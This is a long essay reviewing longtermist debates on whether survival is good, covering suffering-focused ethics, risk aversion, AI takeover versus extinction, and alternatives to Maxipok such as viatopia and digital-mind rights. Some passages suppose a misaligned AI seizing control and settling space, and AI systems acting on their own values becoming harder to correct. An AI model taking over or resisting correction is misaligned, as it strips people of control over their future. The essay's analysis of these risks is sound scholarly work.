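Animals are one possible source of great suffering. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine humanity spreading into space much as it is now, taking other species along. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans by about ten thousand to one, and insects and spiders by at least a hundred million to one. Most small wild animals die young and painfully. In the paper's model, total welfare is positive if each creature's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. If a person has a million times as many neurons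 as an insect, the person counts a million times as much under the first rule but only a thousand times as much under the second. Nobody knows which rule is better, or whether neurons are the right thing to count.

MacAskill doubts that wild animals will matter much in the long run. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital beings could live in far more places than animals can. He therefore expects the solar system alone to hold over a billion times as many digital beings as wild animals.

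If he is right, the welfare of digital minds will matter far more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that future people might create sentient robots as workers, or simulate minds for experiments and entertainment. These minds could suffer even if their owners were only indifferent to them. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, stresses that the beings able to suffer may have no power. Small, strange minds, for example, might have nothing to trade and no way to leave.

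Some suffering could be deliberate. Anthis mentions war games, revenge, religion and sadism as possible motives. It could also come from people carrying out threats against rivals who care about the victims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such tactics to use few resources because conflict is bad for everyone involved, but a few resources could still produce a great deal of suffering if somebody designed minds to feel as much pain as possible.

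### How much suffering counts

Two people can agree on everything that will happen in a future and still disagree about whether that future is worth having. Suppose it contains 1,000 units of happiness and 50 units of suffering. Someone who weighs them equally values it at 950, while someone who thinks suffering counts thirty times as much values it at −500. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering, so if the 50 units include any torture, the future is worse than nothing.

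Anthony DiGiovanni defended views of this last kind in a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz. His main argument uses the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which can be illustrated by comparing two worlds. In the first, a million people have wonderful lives, worth 100 each, for a total of 100 million. In the second, a million people live in torment, at −100 each, alongside 300 million people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The second total is 200 million, so anyone who simply adds up welfare has to prefer the second world. Counting suffering ten times as much doesn't avoid the problem, because adding another billion barely good lives makes the second total higher again. The only views that avoid it are those on which small pleasures can't outweigh torment.

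Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, but the lexical view is also hard to accept, because it implies that we should give up a paradise for trillions of people to avoid a tiny chance that one person is tortured. DiGiovanni acknowledges that every theory in this area has some unwelcome implication, and argues only that views focused on suffering deserve more weight than longtermists usually give them.

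Others think that creating happy people adds no value but creating miserable people is bad. On this view, the lives of people who don't yet exist can count against survival but not in its favour. However, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction at the time of its publication would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths. Someone with this view must therefore weigh the deaths of everyone now alive against whatever misery their descendants would suffer.

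Attitudes to risk can matter as much as attitudes to suffering. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that people who want a long and happy future may succeed in making it long and fail to make it happy. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 1 and a 30% chance of one worth −1. The expected value is 0.4. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious person starts from the worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of doing better. If that person squares the probability, survival is worth

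−1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02,

which is slightly worse than extinction at 0.

### Infernotopia

*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how survival can look bad even to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally at everyday scales. The argument assumes that value has an upper limit but no lower one, because a solar system full of beings in lifelong agony, which MacAskill and Assadi call "Common-sense Infernotopia", would get worse without limit as it grew.

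Suppose that a single common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit of value, which we can set at 1, and that one star system full of torment is worth −1. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody devotes a billionth of the 10²² star systems within reach to torment, the expected loss is

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10²² = 10,000.

The best future anyone could create would gain at most 1. Someone who accepts this scale of value would have to regard survival as a terrible gamble even if they were almost certain that everything would go well.

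MacAskill and Assadi point out that promoting extinction might then be among the best things anyone could do. This seems a better reason to doubt the scale than to doubt the value of survival. But the alternatives also have problems. If badness also has a limit close to what one star system can hold, making an infernotopia ten times larger makes it hardly any worse. If neither goodness nor badness has a limit, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. On this last view, though, good futures can be as large as bad ones, and whether the future is good or bad overall depends mainly on what people are likely to do with it.

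### What future people are likely to want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic about this. Future people might want for others what we would want after careful reflection, the exact opposite, or things we are indifferent to. They argue that the opposite is very unlikely, because there are countless things to want and hardly anyone would happen to want exactly what we think is bad. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would be indifferent to whether we are happy or miserable.

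They infer that people will devote far more resources to creating happiness than to creating misery. They also think deliberate effort will account for most of the total welfare, since a mind designed to be as happy as possible could produce much more welfare from the same energy than a mind designed to do a job. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a small part of that goes to intense experiences.

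DiGiovanni replies that the worst harms have mostly been side effects. A person in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large new source of human-caused suffering would have missed factory farming. He also argues that good things are harder to make than bad ones. If a good life requires friendship, freedom and knowledge as well as pleasure, an attempt to create one can fail in many ways, but pain is bad on its own. Anthis has never heard anyone defend the reverse. Anyone who accepts Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that a near-best future is a narrow target should take this argument seriously, because a terrible future doesn't seem to be as narrow a target.

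We can test the argument about intentions with a simple sum. Suppose people use 10% of all resources to create as much happiness as possible, 0.1% to create as much misery as possible, and the remaining 89.9% for purposes that have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Let a unit of resources produce 1 unit of value in the first use and −1 in the second, and let s be the suffering that a unit causes as a side effect in the third. The total is

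0.1 − 0.001 − 0.899 × s,

which is positive as long as s is below about 0.11. If deliberately happy minds are a hundred times as efficient as working ones, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz think they could be, side effects are unlikely to reach that level. But if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the limit falls to about 0.01, and the answer is no longer clear. So the claim that more people aim at good than at harm does support survival on ordinary views. It can't reassure someone who gives suffering much greater weight, and it depends on a reasonable share of resources going to altruistic ends at all.

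### Whether survivors could stop

Another common argument is that survival has option value, because it lets people choose later. If our descendants discover that settling space would do more harm than good, they can decide not to do it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz support reducing extinction risk but don't think this argument adds much. They argue that people who would give up settling the galaxy for moral reasons would have to be unusually wise, unselfish and well coordinated, and that such people would probably have settled it well anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't give up settlement.

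Suppose careful people control the future in 60% of cases and indifferent people in 40%. Under careful people, settling space would be worth 1 in 50% of all cases and −1 in 10%. Under indifferent people, it would always be worth −1. If nobody ever stopped settlement, the expected value would be zero. If the careful people stopped it whenever it was going to be bad, the expected value would be 0.1, but they would have prevented only a fifth of the expected harm. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop is worth 0.07.

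Anthis goes further and calls the argument circular, because it tells pessimists that humanity will have options when their worry is that humanity will use those options badly. A civilisation would also be hard to shut down once it had sent self-copying probes to other stars. The charge of circularity is fair when pessimists distrust human values, but weaker when they expect the harm to come from evolution or aliens. Anthis accepts that pessimists of the second kind could still trust people to respond well.

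Individuals might also escape great suffering by ending their lives. Most people who could do so don't, and suicide accounts for about 1.7% of deaths in the United States, which suggests that most people find life worth living. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat this as limited evidence. People may stay alive because others depend on them or because they are afraid of dying, and evolution would favour a strong will to live even in unhappy animals. Still, suicide is 10 to 25 times as common among people with depression, so the figures do seem to reflect how well people's lives are going. But they aren't evidence about beings who can't make that choice, such as a caged hen or a digital mind whose owner could restore it from a backup.

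### Confidence, doubt and judgment calls

By 2022 the two sides had produced a long list of considerations but no agreed way of combining them. Anthis scored more than twenty, giving arguments for and against many of them. Combining the scores in various ways gave a highly negative total about 30% of the time, a weakly negative one 40% of the time and a weakly positive one 30% of the time. These percentages show how often combining his rough personal scores produced each result, not how likely the future is to be bad, and Anthis recommends treating all such estimates with great caution. He concludes that the future's expected value is not highly positive and that longtermists should shift some of their effort from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future.

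In March 2025 the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) on whether extra work should go towards preventing extinction or towards improving the futures in which we survive. The day after it ended, Buhler (2025) questioned whether anyone is in a position to say that survival is good, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*. Two experts could consider every argument about aliens, digital minds and human values and still disagree, because they weigh them differently. Buhler calls these weightings judgment calls and asks why we should trust them.

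He suggests that evolution may explain the optimistic ones. People who felt that humanity should continue and grow would have tended to leave more descendants, whether or not they were right. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, he adds that evolution has never selected against anyone for being wrong about effects millions of years away. If beliefs about those effects depend on intuitions that nothing has ever corrected, he argues, we should remain agnostic. He is clear that this does not support pessimism.

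One critic replied in the comments that Buhler had told a plausible story without showing that such beliefs are heritable or that natural selection ever favoured them. The critic said one could as easily claim that evolution favours people who ignore the distant future and look after their families. The critic also pointed out that many people see no value in creating extra happy lives, which is surprising if evolution has made us favour growth. Another critic argued that every belief rests on judgment calls, including belief in an external world, so we should try to make those calls well instead of giving them up. Buhler answered that he was asking only whether these particular calls are reliable.

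The critics seem right that the story about optimism needs evidence. The point about missing feedback is harder to dismiss, but it applies to far more than survival. If nobody can judge what is good for the distant future, including which values or institutions to lock in, then work to improve the quality of the future also loses its long-term justification.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines what follows if we have no idea whether life will be good in a million years. We may be that ignorant, since in one long study the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance after about five years. If we then treat good and bad futures as equally likely and equally extreme, they cancel out, and the future's expected value falls from perhaps 10²⁸ lives to zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time, so if eight billion people were alive, reducing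 the risk by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

This result requires an exact balance. If the chance of a good future were 50.0001% and the chance of an equally extreme bad one 49.9999%, the expected value would be 2 × 10²² lives, and swapping the two probabilities would make it equally negative. Poor forecasts don't show that the balance is exact. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that people rarely aim at misery is a reason to expect some imbalance, and it doesn't require predicting any particular event. But the calculation does show that the expected value depends heavily on very small differences in judgment.

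### Preventing extinction and preventing AI takeover

People who doubt that a human future would be good can still have reasons to prevent extinction if something worse would take our place. Let p be the chance that another civilisation settles our part of space if we don't, and x how many times worse its settlement would be than ours. DiGiovanni's critique shows that a pessimist should want humanity to survive only if x is greater than 1 ÷ p. On MacAskill's estimates, p is about 75%, so the other civilisation would have to be more than a third worse than us. It would also arrive later and reach less of space, so it would have to be even worse than that for a pessimist to favour our survival.

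Brauner and Grosse-Holz think others would probably be worse by our standards, because our values come partly from human brains and cultures. They add that humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. They estimate that this relief would do more good than settlement would do harm, assuming people will spend 40 times as much on helping as on harming. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, which reverses the result, but neither figure is well supported.

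AI takeover is different because a misaligned AI would probably settle space itself. Preventing a pandemic that kills everyone replaces an empty future with a human one, while preventing a takeover replaces an AI's future with a human one. The table shows the gain from each, counting an empty future as zero.

| Value of a human future | Value of an AI future | Gain from preventing extinction | Gain from preventing AI takeover |
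|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 10 | 11 |
| −10 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| −10 | −8 | −10 | −2 |

An optimist favours both kinds of work, while a pessimist might favour only work on AI, or neither. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even someone with the most sceptical moral outlook they can construct should probably favour preventing AI takeover, because an AI with other goals might create huge numbers of digital minds and not care how they felt. DiGiovanni very tentatively suspects that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Anthis considers the comparison extremely unclear, and warns that an AI aligned with human values might care about other beings only as much as humans do.

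### Why almost none of them favours extinction

Almost none of these writers wants to bring about extinction, even though they think survival might be bad. Anthis wants to improve the future before humanity spreads through space, and Buhler is agnostic. DiGiovanni argues only that people may reasonably choose not to work on extinction risk, and gives several reasons against trying to increase it. Violence would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. Altruists should cooperate with people who have other values, and nearly all of those people want humanity to continue. Anyone who might be wrong about ethics should also be very reluctant to do something that is very wrong by common-sense standards.

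*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replies to the argument from risk aversion. It argues that even a very cautious person needn't conclude that we should hasten human extinction, because it might be better to reduce the dangers that future people will face. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that some philosophers also think humanity's continued existence matters for its own sake, apart from the welfare of future people.

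An attempt to cause extinction would also probably fail, and failure could produce the future these writers most fear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that pandemics and nuclear wars are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might be poorer, more hostile to one another and more willing to race for dangerous technology, and their descendants could still settle the galaxy. For the same reason, much of the work that prevents extinction also improves the futures in which humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing these smaller catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. DiGiovanni grants much of this, but notes that many longtermists choose to work on the risks most likely to kill everyone, so their work doesn't bring all of that benefit.

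## What to aim for instead, and the case for keeping the rule

Someone who gives up Maxipok still has to decide what to fund or vote for. MacAskill, Assadi and Cotton-Barratt have proposed other aims. These are easiest to compare on a decision that Maxipok doesn't settle. Suppose governments are negotiating a treaty under which the first company to reach an asteroid would own it forever. If the treaty doesn't affect existential risk, Maxipok gives no reason to prefer one version to another.

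### Other aims

*Beyond Existential Risk* ends with a broader principle, to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur." A government that followed it would try to make ownership of the asteroids temporary or, failing that, more widely shared. It would still try to prevent extinction, which is permanent. But the principle includes no way to weigh one lock-in against another. A government that refused every harmful lock-in would reject a measure that removed a 20% risk of extinction but permanently reduced the future's value by 1%. To avoid that mistake, it would have to go back to calculating expected value.

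MacAskill and Assadi also suggest working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A funder can use this threshold to put pandemics and treaties on the same list. A pandemic with a 1% chance of ending humanity easily qualifies. The asteroid treaty would also qualify if it had a 5% chance of setting a permanent rule for all of space that made the future 2% better or worse, since 5% of 2% is 0.1%.

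But the list could get long. An American presidential election would qualify on the same numbers if the winner had a 5% chance of shaping such a rule. The threshold also measures how much depends on an event, not how much any one funder could change.

MacAskill's preferred aim is viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this as a stage that people can reach on the way to a near-best future, before they know what that future looks like. MacAskill lists things that would help a society whatever its aim, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help it choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. A government aiming for viatopia might therefore let companies mine asteroids, which would make people richer, but refuse them permanent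 ownership because such ownership would close off options.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. He objects that protopians can't decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his own list, which he calls provisional, includes both abundance and safety without ranking them, so it doesn't settle that choice either. He also wants a viatopia to be hard to overturn, which is a mild form of lock-in.

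Cotton-Barratt proposes "good reflective governance", which the essay *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* describes as governance that keeps examining its own goals, methods and results. Cotton-Barratt accepts something close to Dichotomy. He thinks the great futures are all roughly equal in value, and that people could reach one only by getting very many decisions right. They would be very unlikely to do that by luck, so they would need a reliably good way of making decisions.

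He thinks people can usually plan less than twenty years ahead, and can foresee almost nothing beyond a thousand years. Extinction is an exception because it lasts. But a society that made decisions well enough might also last, because it would take care to pass on that ability. He therefore wants people to aim for such a society as well as to avoid catastrophe. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, and the chance of then reaching good reflective governance is 25%, the chance of a great future is 20%. Raising the first chance by one percentage point would add 0.25 points to the chance of a great future, while raising the second by one point would add 0.8. So even someone who thinks that futures are either great or nearly worthless may have reason to do more than Maxipok requires.

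However, Cotton-Barratt doesn't want anyone to set up such a government yet, because nobody knows what it needs, and a thoughtful dictatorship that had missed something important could be just as stable. For now, he would encourage honesty, cooperation and research into what good reflective governance might look like. He is sceptical of most other attempts to change the distant future. By his reasoning, the best asteroid treaty would probably leave the question of ownership to wiser people.

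### Proposals for governments and funders

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists many proposals for pursuing these aims. MacAskill warns that many may prove misguided or even harmful, and that some may conflict with reducing existential risk.

One option is to make new laws and institutions temporary. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years, on the grounds that the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade other countries to join a project led by the United States. MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a certain amount of computation.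 This would make sense if AI systems could do centuries' worth of thinking in a year, because a law that lasted twenty calendar years would then span thousands of years' worth of thinking.

For space, he proposes delaying large claims or making them conditional on international approval. Almost none of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of that energy could outgrow all the others without a war. Restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. A new law on mining could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Hardly anyone would object today, because few people expect such travel within thirty years.

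Other proposals would improve how people make decisions. Countries could adopt approval voting, in which voters support as many candidates as they like. An independent agency could rate AI models by how well they help people reason. Donors could pay for the computing power to have AI systems research long-term strategy, once the systems are good enough at it.

Some of these ideas go against what many people who work on AI safety want. MacAskill thinks that a single project to build superintelligence looks worse once people care about the quality of the future. He also wants developers to give AI systems good values, not only make them obedient. An AI that cared about people to some degree might let them keep a flourishing society on Earth even if it took control of everything else. But he accepts that this could involve a serious trade-off. A system that acts on its own moral views may be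 harder to correct, so work on an AI's values could make a takeover more likely as well as less bad.

### Whether the work would achieve anything

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is tractability, or how much progress extra work would make. This is why he ranks the quality of the future alongside survival and not above it, even though he thinks quality is the larger and more neglected problem.

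In their supplement for Forethought, he and Trammell give several reasons for pessimism. Most people already want to survive, so someone who works on survival only has to convince them of the danger. Someone who works on how distant galaxies are used has to make people care about something new, and may meet opposition. For example, companies that profit from owning AI systems have a reason to oppose giving those systems rights.

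Many ways of improving survival also don't require anyone else's agreement. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for research into making AI safe, whereas rules on space or AI rights usually need legislation, often in several countries. Some of these issues will arise only after AI can do most of the research, which may make today's work redundant. The field of AI safety also took many years to develop, and a new field might not have that long. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought work on quality looked better if AGI was at least three years away, so anyone who now expects AGI sooner than that has more reason to worry about this shortage of time.

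They are optimistic partly because tractability varies less than people might think. Suppose that each doubling of the resources spent on a typical problem solves another 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it is ten times more tractable, one doubling solves all of it. Few large, neglected problems can be that easy. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that problems people can make any progress on usually differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100.

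They add that nobody can be sure an unexplored problem is hopeless. If there is a 10% chance that a new field is as tractable as AI safety, its expected tractability is at least a tenth of AI safety's. There are also many fields to try, and if ten of them each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one was that tractable would be about 65%.

Experience persuades them more than any of this. They were once very sceptical about work on AI takeover. A decade earlier, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only places to do it, and now there are dozens. Researchers made progress by working on "baby" versions of the problem, such as understanding existing AI systems. People could do the same here. Before anyone has to decide who owns a galaxy, they could work out who should own the minerals in an asteroid. They could also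 work out what values to give today's AI systems.

This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that people can build a field. Dozens of organisations could be working to prevent AI takeover without having made it much less likely. The argument about doublings has a more serious gap, because it holds only if the work pushes the future in the right direction.

### The direction of the effect

The EA Forum user Davidmanheim (2025) questioned this assumption in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, during the Forum's debate week in March 2025. He argued that people know the main sources of existential risk and have some idea how to reduce them, if only by not creating the dangers, but that nobody has a comparable list of ways to improve the next few thousand years. He thinks societies are so complicated that most attempts would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others,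 and that people don't know which futures are more likely.

Suppose a project would change the future by the same amount in either direction, with a 55% chance of making it better and a 45% chance of making it worse. The expected benefit is only a tenth of what it would be if the project were certain to make the future better, and at even odds it would be zero. A 55% chance could therefore cancel a tenfold advantage in scale, even if the project were cheap and certain to have some effect.

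Nick Laing, a commenter, largely agreed, but pointed to campaigns that had improved the future by changing laws and norms in their own time, including those for the abolition of slavery, votes for women and free HIV treatment. These examples show that people can often tell which direction is better, at least over a century or two. They are weaker evidence about proposals whose benefits would come only after people had settled other stars.

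The AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John argued instead that people could predictably shape the distant future if they could build powerful AI agents with stable goals that they understood. Davidmanheim replied that this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, so it is really an argument for alignment research, which most people see as closer to preventing existential risk. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a terrible outcome. Derek Shiller defended a more general version of John's claim, that technology will help people build institutions that keep to their purposes. Such institutions would make effects last longer, but people would still have to work out which purposes to choose.

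Well-meant work on existential risk can backfire too, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. For example, fear of AI helped start the race to build it. Davidmanheim's objection still seems right about the more ambitious proposals. It is weaker against temporary laws and delays, since people who don't know which direction is better have a reason to keep the choice open. Even these measures can do harm if a good institution expires along with the bad ones.

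### Legal rights for digital minds

AI rights are a hard case for all of these aims, because a mistake in either direction could be enormous. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. If they can suffer and humans own them, the result could be a moral catastrophe involving most of the minds that ever exist. He thinks this is the more likely mistake, because companies will probably train AI systems not to ask for rights in order to keep owning them.

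But digital minds could reproduce far faster than people. Suppose a million of them could vote and their number doubled every month. After 13 months there would be about 8.2 billion, roughly as many as there are humans, and a month later they would have about two thirds of all votes. Humans would then depend on the goodwill of minds whose values they might not understand. Forethought warns that granting too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control of AI.

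A person who follows Maxipok would compare policies only by how they affect the chance of catastrophe. If denying digital minds all rights made a takeover slightly less likely, that would be the better policy, as long as the resulting society was not bad enough to count as a catastrophe itself. Under the Surviving and Flourishing model, strong rights could be worth granting even if they lowered the chance of survival from 80% to 79%, provided they made the surviving future more than about 1.3% better (80 ÷ 79 ≈ 1.013). If most future minds are digital, how people treat them could easily change the value of the future by more than that.

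Some rights carry less risk than others. Welfare rights would protect digital minds from suffering, and perhaps let them ask to be switched off. Economic rights would let them own themselves and earn money. MacAskill thinks both might make AI systems less inclined to take over, because they would have more to lose, and might slow AI development by making AI labour more expensive. These rights could therefore reduce existential risk.

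Political rights are riskier. Suppose giving digital minds the vote has a 60% chance of making the future 10% better and a 40% chance of making it 20% worse. The expected change is a 2% loss, even though the vote would probably do good. An expiry date would offer little protection, because once digital minds were the majority, they could decide whether to renew their own right to vote. Human ownership of digital minds could be just as hard to end, since the owners would have all the votes and would benefit from it.

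This suggests starting with protections against suffering, which a later government could revise, and delaying votes for digital minds until people understand the minds they are creating. MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments for AI rights, and says he doesn't know what a good society of humans and digital minds would look like. But if companies create billions of minds that suffer while people wait, a better law later won't undo that suffering.

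A funder can act now. MacAskill suggests encouraging more AI companies to hire people to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has, and getting governments to mention digital welfare in policy statements, even vaguely. He also wants early public discussion of economic and political rights. This would be cheap, but a careless campaign could make the idea look ridiculous or win rights that are unsafe to grant, so Davidmanheim's worry about direction applies here too.

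### Why someone might keep Maxipok

The case for keeping Maxipok begins with Cotton-Barratt's point that people should judge a heuristic by how often it guides them well. Suppose a funder who follows Maxipok usually picks projects that do 60% as much good as the best available. A funder who tries to weigh everything might find the best project half the time and waste the money the other half. The second funder would average only 50%, despite having the more accurate theory.

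However, the size of a rule's gains and losses matters as well as how often it works. Suppose following Maxipok raises expected value by 0.01 percentage points in each of 99 decisions, but in the hundredth it leads people to create the Strong World Government, which lowers it by 4 points. The rule has worked 99% of the time but lost about 3 points overall. One solution is to keep Maxipok for ordinary funding decisions and set it aside whenever a measure would create something permanent. That seems better than using it everywhere or abandoning it, and it takes far less calculation than estimating the value of every possible future.

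Another argument for Maxipok is that rivals can agree on it. A commenter on a forum summary of the case against the rule pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter feared that people who gave up on Maxipok would be drawn towards drastic action on their own. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), John described trajectory changes as just long-term power grabs by people with particular values, which he called a cynical and oversimplified version of a view he roughly holds.

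This is a strong argument against trying to lock in anyone's values, but not against postponing decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, at the height of their rivalry, and agreed that no country could claim the Moon or any other celestial body, without having to agree on what anyone should eventually do there. Temporary agreements may also be easier to reach than permanent ones, as Intelsat suggests, because a country that dislikes the terms can hope to change them later.

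Defenders of Maxipok can also appeal to history. Stalin and Mao killed millions of people in the name of a better society, while someone who only wants humanity to survive doesn't need a vision of an ideal society. In the debate week's *Discussion Thread*, one voter felt uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring it exists, because visions they would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to them now.

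In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill also argues against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could make their errors permanent. His idea of viatopia is meant to avoid this.

But MacAskill also wants to empower responsible people, and somebody has to decide who they are. His model of value as a product of factors could even favour putting one person in charge. Suppose the future is worth something only if people get five questions right. If a different group settles each question and has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five answers are right is about 8%. A single ruler could have a 50% chance of getting all five right, despite being less reliable than the groups on each question. MacAskill warns that people may be wrong about who is responsible, especially if they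 choose themselves, and recommends sharing power so that different moral views can compete and compromise.

The historical argument doesn't entirely support Maxipok, either. Fear of extinction could be enough to make someone support a world government or universal surveillance, even without a utopian vision.

### The 2025 debate week

During the debate week, EA Forum users voted on whether to put extra effort into preventing extinction or into improving the future if humanity survives. They could place themselves anywhere on a scale between the two and explain their position.

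Many voters who favoured preventing extinction did so because they thought it was more tractable. One thought that improving the future was probably more important but much less tractable, and another called preventing extinction a "necessary precondition" for everything else. Among those who favoured improving the future, several cared mainly about preventing suffering or doubted that the future would be good. Another observed that nearly everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future.

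People interpreted the statement differently, so the votes don't measure a single disagreement. The organisers meant total extinction, not just human extinction, so a takeover by AI systems might count as survival even if every human died. One voter ignored this definition, saying it completely changed the meaning of the statement.

Participants in the week's online symposium had the same problem. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill thought there was perhaps a 1–5% chance of passing the point of no return, for example if humans and most other mammals died and no other species ever developed advanced technology. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% without a global moratorium, partly because he doubted that AI systems that replaced us would count as life or matter morally.

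Some participants questioned the point of the exercise. jackva argued that few projects clearly serve one goal and not the other, and worried that debating the choice in public would make effective altruists look out of touch with nearly everyone else who tries to do good. jackva thought it would be better to win more support for reducing existential risk in a broad sense, which mostly serves both goals. Toby Tremlett, who organised the week, replied that his aim was to get forum users to examine their assumptions, not to persuade outsiders. He also thought Forethought would disagree that so few projects clearly serve only one goal. Another EA Forum contributor had thought of some activities that would improve the future without doing much for survival, but judged them less effective than work that did both.

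The complaint is probably right about most donors' decisions. Someone choosing between two charities that prevent pandemics can support the better one without deciding whether survival or the quality of the future matters more, since even a pandemic that left survivors could destroy democracies and make people less trusting. But an official drafting the charter of an international AI project has to decide who will control the technology and whether the arrangement will ever expire. Two charters could be equally good at preventing extinction but lead to very different futures, and Maxipok would give the official no reason to prefer either.
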